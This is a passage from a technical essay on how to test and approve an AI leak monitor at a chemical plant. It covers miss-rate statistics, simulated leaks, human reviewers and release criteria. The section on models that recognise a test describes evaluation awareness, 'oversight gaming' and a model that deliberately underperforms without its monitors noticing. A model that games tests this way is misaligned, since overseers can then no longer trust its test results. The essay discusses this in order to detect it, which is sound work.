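| Misses allowed | Leaks needed | Chance that a monitor with a miss rate of 1 in 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 37% |
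| 1 | 4,750 | 53% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 65% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 74% |

Engineers have to choose the row before the test starts. If they begin with the first row and move to the second after a miss, they give the monitor an extra chance to pass by luck.

The leaks must also be independent. Suppose a team films 30 leaks and makes 100 versions of each by changing the brightness and the camera angle. If the errors on versions of the same leak have a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 cases are equivalent to about 59 independent ones by the formula for repeated frames. A perfect score then supports a miss rate below 5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent cases would support.

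The result is also an average over the kinds of leak in the test. If the test has 3,000 leaks split equally among ten kinds, a perfect score is evidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 overall, but only that it is below 1 in 100 for each kind.

### Simulated and staged leaks

No plant has 3,000 recorded leaks, so most of the cases will have to be simulated or staged. Pramono and colleagues used a simulator because it supplies the right answer with every scene and can produce scenes that weren't in any model's training data. They chose a physics simulator over an AI video generator because generated videos often break physical laws. A generated plume, for example, might not spread or drift like real vapour.

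A simulator leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of. They may include fog and low sun but not a spider's web on the lens, a contractor's van parked in front of the valve, or a permit filed under the wrong valve number.

Staged releases include the real cameras and weather but also have limits. Liquid nitrogen makes a convincing white cloud and won't burn, but a hydrocarbon sensor doesn't respond to it. Engineers would have to enter a gas reading by hand, so the test would no longer cover the sensor. Everyone on site also knows the release is coming, so it is a poor test of how people respond.

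Even a few real leaks can show whether the simulated ones are realistic enough. Suppose the monitor misses none of 3,000 simulated leaks but three of 59 real ones. If its real miss rate were 1 in 1,000, it would miss three or more of 59 only about once in 30,000 such tests. The simulated leaks must therefore be easier to detect than the real ones, so the 3,000 successes are weak evidence of how the monitor will perform in the plant.

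### Repeats and small variants

The tests so far give the monitor each case once, which can make it look more dependable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. The drop means the models got many questions right on one attempt and wrong on another, because a model that always failed the same questions would have scored the same either way.

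Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text, which is a bad sign for a monitor that relies on a camera. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 86% isn't an estimate for ordinary scenes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult tests don't represent average use.

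The wording of the prompt affects which cases are hard for a model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 science questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. On a scale where 1 means the questions would rank in the same order of difficulty every time, a single configuration scored at most 0.65. On three other question sets, averaging over all 32 configurations gave at least 0.91, excluding cases where a single configuration scored under 0.2. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, if one configuration scores 0.6, six together would score 0.9. If an engineer collects the monitor's failures under only one prompt, those failures may reflect the prompt as much as the plumes.

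At the plant, engineers could run each case ten times unchanged and then with changes that shouldn't matter, such as slightly different brightness or sensor readings listed in another order. The response should stay the same. Counting errors over all the runs isn't enough, because two monitors that each miss a leak on 10% of runs can be very different:

- One misses every leak on one run in ten. If its errors are independent, three looks reduce its miss rate to 0.1%.
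- The other misses the same one leak in ten on every run. However often it looks, its miss rate stays at 10%.

Occasional errors are a particular problem for false alarms because each check is another chance to make one. If a monitor checks a harmless plume every ten seconds and has an independent 1% chance of escalating it each time, it has a 45% chance of sending a needless message within ten minutes. The test should therefore include plumes from start to finish as well as single moments.

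### The monitor and its reviewers together

Suppose the monitor passes a test on 3,000 leaks without missing any, shutting the line for 1,800 and sending the other 1,200 to a reviewer. If reviewers miss 10% of the leaks sent to them, the plant misses 120 of the 3,000, or 4%. That is about forty times the 0.1% miss rate that the test of the monitor alone supports.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, present a method for approving the whole combination. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and the researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, designed it for office work done by AI agents. In its simplest form it has four steps:

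1. Decide what counts as success on a case, run the AI on representative cases and save the results.
2. On one part of the cases, try different rules for when to accept the AI's answer and when to send it to a person. Pick the cheapest rule that meets the target success rate.
3. Freeze that rule.
4. Apply it to cases that played no part in choosing it. Approve it only if the lower confidence bound on the success rate is at or above the target.

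The success rate of the combination is

c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases the AI keeps, a is its success rate on those, and h is the reviewers' success rate on the rest.

The case study used 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Among 16 systems, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases by itself and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a clinician and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Over 1,000 cases, the system that is slightly more accurate would cost 96 more reviews. The result depends on how well each system's stated confidence picked out its own errors. (A target of 76% still lets almost one audit in four be wrong, so the study demonstrates the method and not a level of reliability that a plant could accept.)

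The method can use reviewers' measured results or an assumed success rate. If the rate is assumed, the method also calculates the lowest rate at which the system would still qualify. For the monitor with 3,000 leaks, a target of catching 97% requires reviewers to catch about 93% of the leaks they see, so reviewers who miss 10% would fail. The plant then has to show that its reviewers meet this requirement. Catching 95 of 100 recorded leaks isn't enough, because the lower 95% confidence bound on their true rate is just under 90%. If they catch 475 of 500, the bound is about 93%, and they pass.

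READY's basic target is an average over all cases, so the program that calls every plume steam would qualify at 99.9% without any review. Chatrath and colleagues include an optional limit on severe failures, which the plant should make compulsory. The simplest way to do this is to run the whole procedure on leaks alone, as in the example.

The second change is to escalate "can't tell" answers to a person even when the AI's confidence in them is high. In the case study, the AI could return two such verdicts, one for missing data and one for medical ambiguity, but the rule for sending cases to people used only the AI's confidence, so a high-confidence "can't tell" could bypass human review. That is fine for an audit of old records, where "can't tell" may be the right entry to file, but not for a monitor that can't identify a plume.

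READY's simplest form replays saved results, which works only if the decision to ask doesn't change what happens next. A monitor that slows the flow or turns a second camera toward the valve doesn't meet that condition. Chatrath and colleagues say such systems need live runs or a simulation, so part of the test has to take place in the control room with the people who will do the job.

These sessions should cover full shifts, including the end of a night shift, with recorded cases arriving at the expected rate. Reviewers' miss rates depend on how many cases they receive, so one session should exceed the alarm budget. To simulate a surge, engineers could replay a freezing morning when thirty vents steam at once and one plume is a leak. They would record whether anyone found the leak, how long the slowest answers took, and what the monitor did with cases that passed their deadline.

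The link between monitor and reviewer can fail at several points, and each deserves its own drill:

- The message never arrives. The monitor should keep its holding action and call the second person at the deadline.
- The reviewer answers, but the answer doesn't get back. The reviewer's screen should show that the monitor hasn't received it, because otherwise the reviewer will think the case is closed.
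- The answer arrives late. "It's steam" might have been right at 14:01, but if it arrives at 14:09 and the plume has doubled in size, the monitor shouldn't return to full flow because of it.

The third is the easiest to overlook, since everything appears to work again when the connection comes back.

### Silent and limited trials

In a silent trial, the monitor runs on the plant's live cameras and sensors and records what it would have done, without sending messages or moving valves. The plant still relies on its existing gas sensors, patrols and alarms. This is the first test with the plant's real mixture of plumes, so it gives the first trustworthy count of how many messages the monitor would send per day.

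It gives a much poorer estimate of misses. At 100,000 plumes and ten leaks a day, a month includes about 300 leaks, enough to support a miss rate near 1% if the monitor catches them all. At a plant with 1,000 plumes a day, collecting 3,000 leaks would take 82 years. The count also includes only leaks that somebody found, and the monitor and the existing sensors may well miss the same ones.

A trial at Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania recently stopped the launch of Wi-AI, which looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), it had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, and the school switched it off after many false alarms. The hoped-for accuracy was 95%, which might have made it the school's main security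 system, but Superintendent Mark Holtzman told a local television station that it was "not near 95%". The head of CurvePoint, which makes the detector, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment.

The Hempfield school kept its walk-through detector, so nobody's safety depended on the new one, and the district will get its money back because the programme never launched in full. Discovering false alarms this way did much less harm than discovering them through the armed police response at Kenwood.

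The 95% target was a poor one, though. If it meant that 5% of harmless students would set off the detector, a school where 1,000 students arrive each morning would have 50 false alarms a day. If it meant the share of all students classified correctly, a detector that never sounded would easily exceed it, because very few students bring a gun to school. Because guns are so rare, the trial could reveal false alarms but provide almost no evidence of whether Wi-AI would detect a real gun. A school would have to test that separately, with staged cases.

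After a silent trial, the plant can move to a limited one, perhaps on one line during the day shift. The monitor sends real messages and takes holding actions, while the older protections stay on. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking in the Tempe car while testing an unproven system, so the pedestrian had one less protection.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that the monitor behaves the same way in a test as on an ordinary night, which isn't safe to assume with recent general-purpose models. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. The GPT-6.2 highlights reproduced by Mowshowitz include more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. A rise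 from one model to the next doesn't establish that, but a plant that builds its monitor on such a model should plan for that possibility.

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, instead of just doing the task. "Oversight gaming" is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to show. At the plant, the concern would be oversight gaming. For example, a monitor might escalate every doubtful plume during the approval tests because it predicts that a grader will reward caution, and then escalate far fewer in service.

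A monitor could show the same pattern without reasoning about graders. If its training rewarded escalation on simulated vapour but seldom on real footage, it may have learned to escalate when a picture looks simulated.

Reading the model's written reasoning will catch only some of this. OpenAI measures metagaming only when the model writes it down. When testers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. Mowshowitz adds that the model was often already aware of tests "silently". So engineers need to compare what the monitor does in the two settings.

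To check whether a monitor escalates less often when a test is disguised, engineers can insert recorded ambiguous cases into the live stream, with real timestamps and ordinary logs, and give it similar cases in an obvious test. Suppose it escalates 90% of the cases in the obvious test and 80% in the disguised one. With 400 cases in each, the ten-point gap is about four times the standard error. With 50 in each, it's only 1.4 times, which could easily be chance. Engineers can also change one line of the prompt, telling the monitor in one run that this is an exercise and in another that the plant is live. If its decisions change with that line, the monitor isn't ready for release.

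Finding no gap in the comparison is reassuring only about the disguise the engineers used, since the model may have recognized the test in both settings. OpenAI likewise cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. The silent trial helps because it uses the plant's real data stream, although a model might notice that its messages never get an answer.

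### Release criteria and retesting

Two safety standards for automated driving describe how to turn such results into a decision. ISO 21448 (2022) covers road vehicles and deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the design or the sensors can't cope with the situation or because someone misuses the system in a foreseeable way. A working camera that can't tell steam from gas is the same sort of problem. The standard requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, set acceptance criteria, test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and keep monitoring the system after release.

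UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products such as driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. It also calls for independent assessment, and for indicators that show whether the argument's assumptions still hold once the product is in service. For the plant, one claim might be that the monitor dismisses fewer than 1 in 1,000 leaks. The evidence would be the test with 3,000 leaks, and an assumption would be that the staged leaks resemble real ones. A suitable indicator would be the number of dismissed leaks that patrols later find.

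Neither standard was written for chemical plants, and neither sets a miss rate, so the plant has to choose its own limits. It should write them down before the tests begin, when nobody yet knows which limit will be inconvenient. With the invented figures used so far, they might be:

| Test | Limit for release |
|---|---|
| Leaks, monitor alone | No misses in 3,000 independent leaks |
| Leaks, monitor and reviewers together | Lower bound of at least 97% caught in time |
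| Messages in the silent trial | No more than 100 a day, and 20 in any hour |
| Messages about ambiguous plumes | At least 95% name the missing evidence |
| Ten repeats of each dangerous case | No leak missed on more than one run |
| Surge and lost-link drills | Holding action kept and second person called every time |
| Disguised and obvious tests | No clear gap in escalation rates |

A monitor must meet all the limits at once. It could meet the first by escalating everything, but it would then fail the third. If no candidate meets them all, the plant should improve its sensors or add reviewers rather than relax a limit.

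Approval covers only the system that engineers tested. It no longer applies if the plant gets a new model version, prompt, threshold or camera, changes the layout of the reviewer's screen, or reduces the night crew. Some changes happen without anyone at the plant deciding on them. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a plant that uses a model over the internet should insist on a fixed version.

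Rerunning the old test after a repair isn't enough, because engineers may have fixed only the cases in it. Chatrath and colleagues require new cases whenever someone changes the rule after seeing the results. Even with new cases, a monitor with a miss rate right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The correction for trying several thresholds also works here. For ten attempts, it raises the requirement from 3,000 leaks to about 5,300.

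Fresh leaks are scarce, so the quick tests should come first again. The new version has to pass the matched cases and every case that an earlier version failed before it is tested on any new leaks. If the change affects the messages or their number, the reviewers' sessions need repeating too. Waymo's taxis committed several more school-bus violations after the company's software fix, so the plant should keep checking any behaviour it thinks it has fixed.

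Running the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks reduces the review work. If each escalates about 100 plumes a day and their decisions differ on 20, people need to examine only those 20 to see what the update changed. The comparison can't reveal a leak that neither version escalates, so the plant still needs its gas sensors and patrols to find those.
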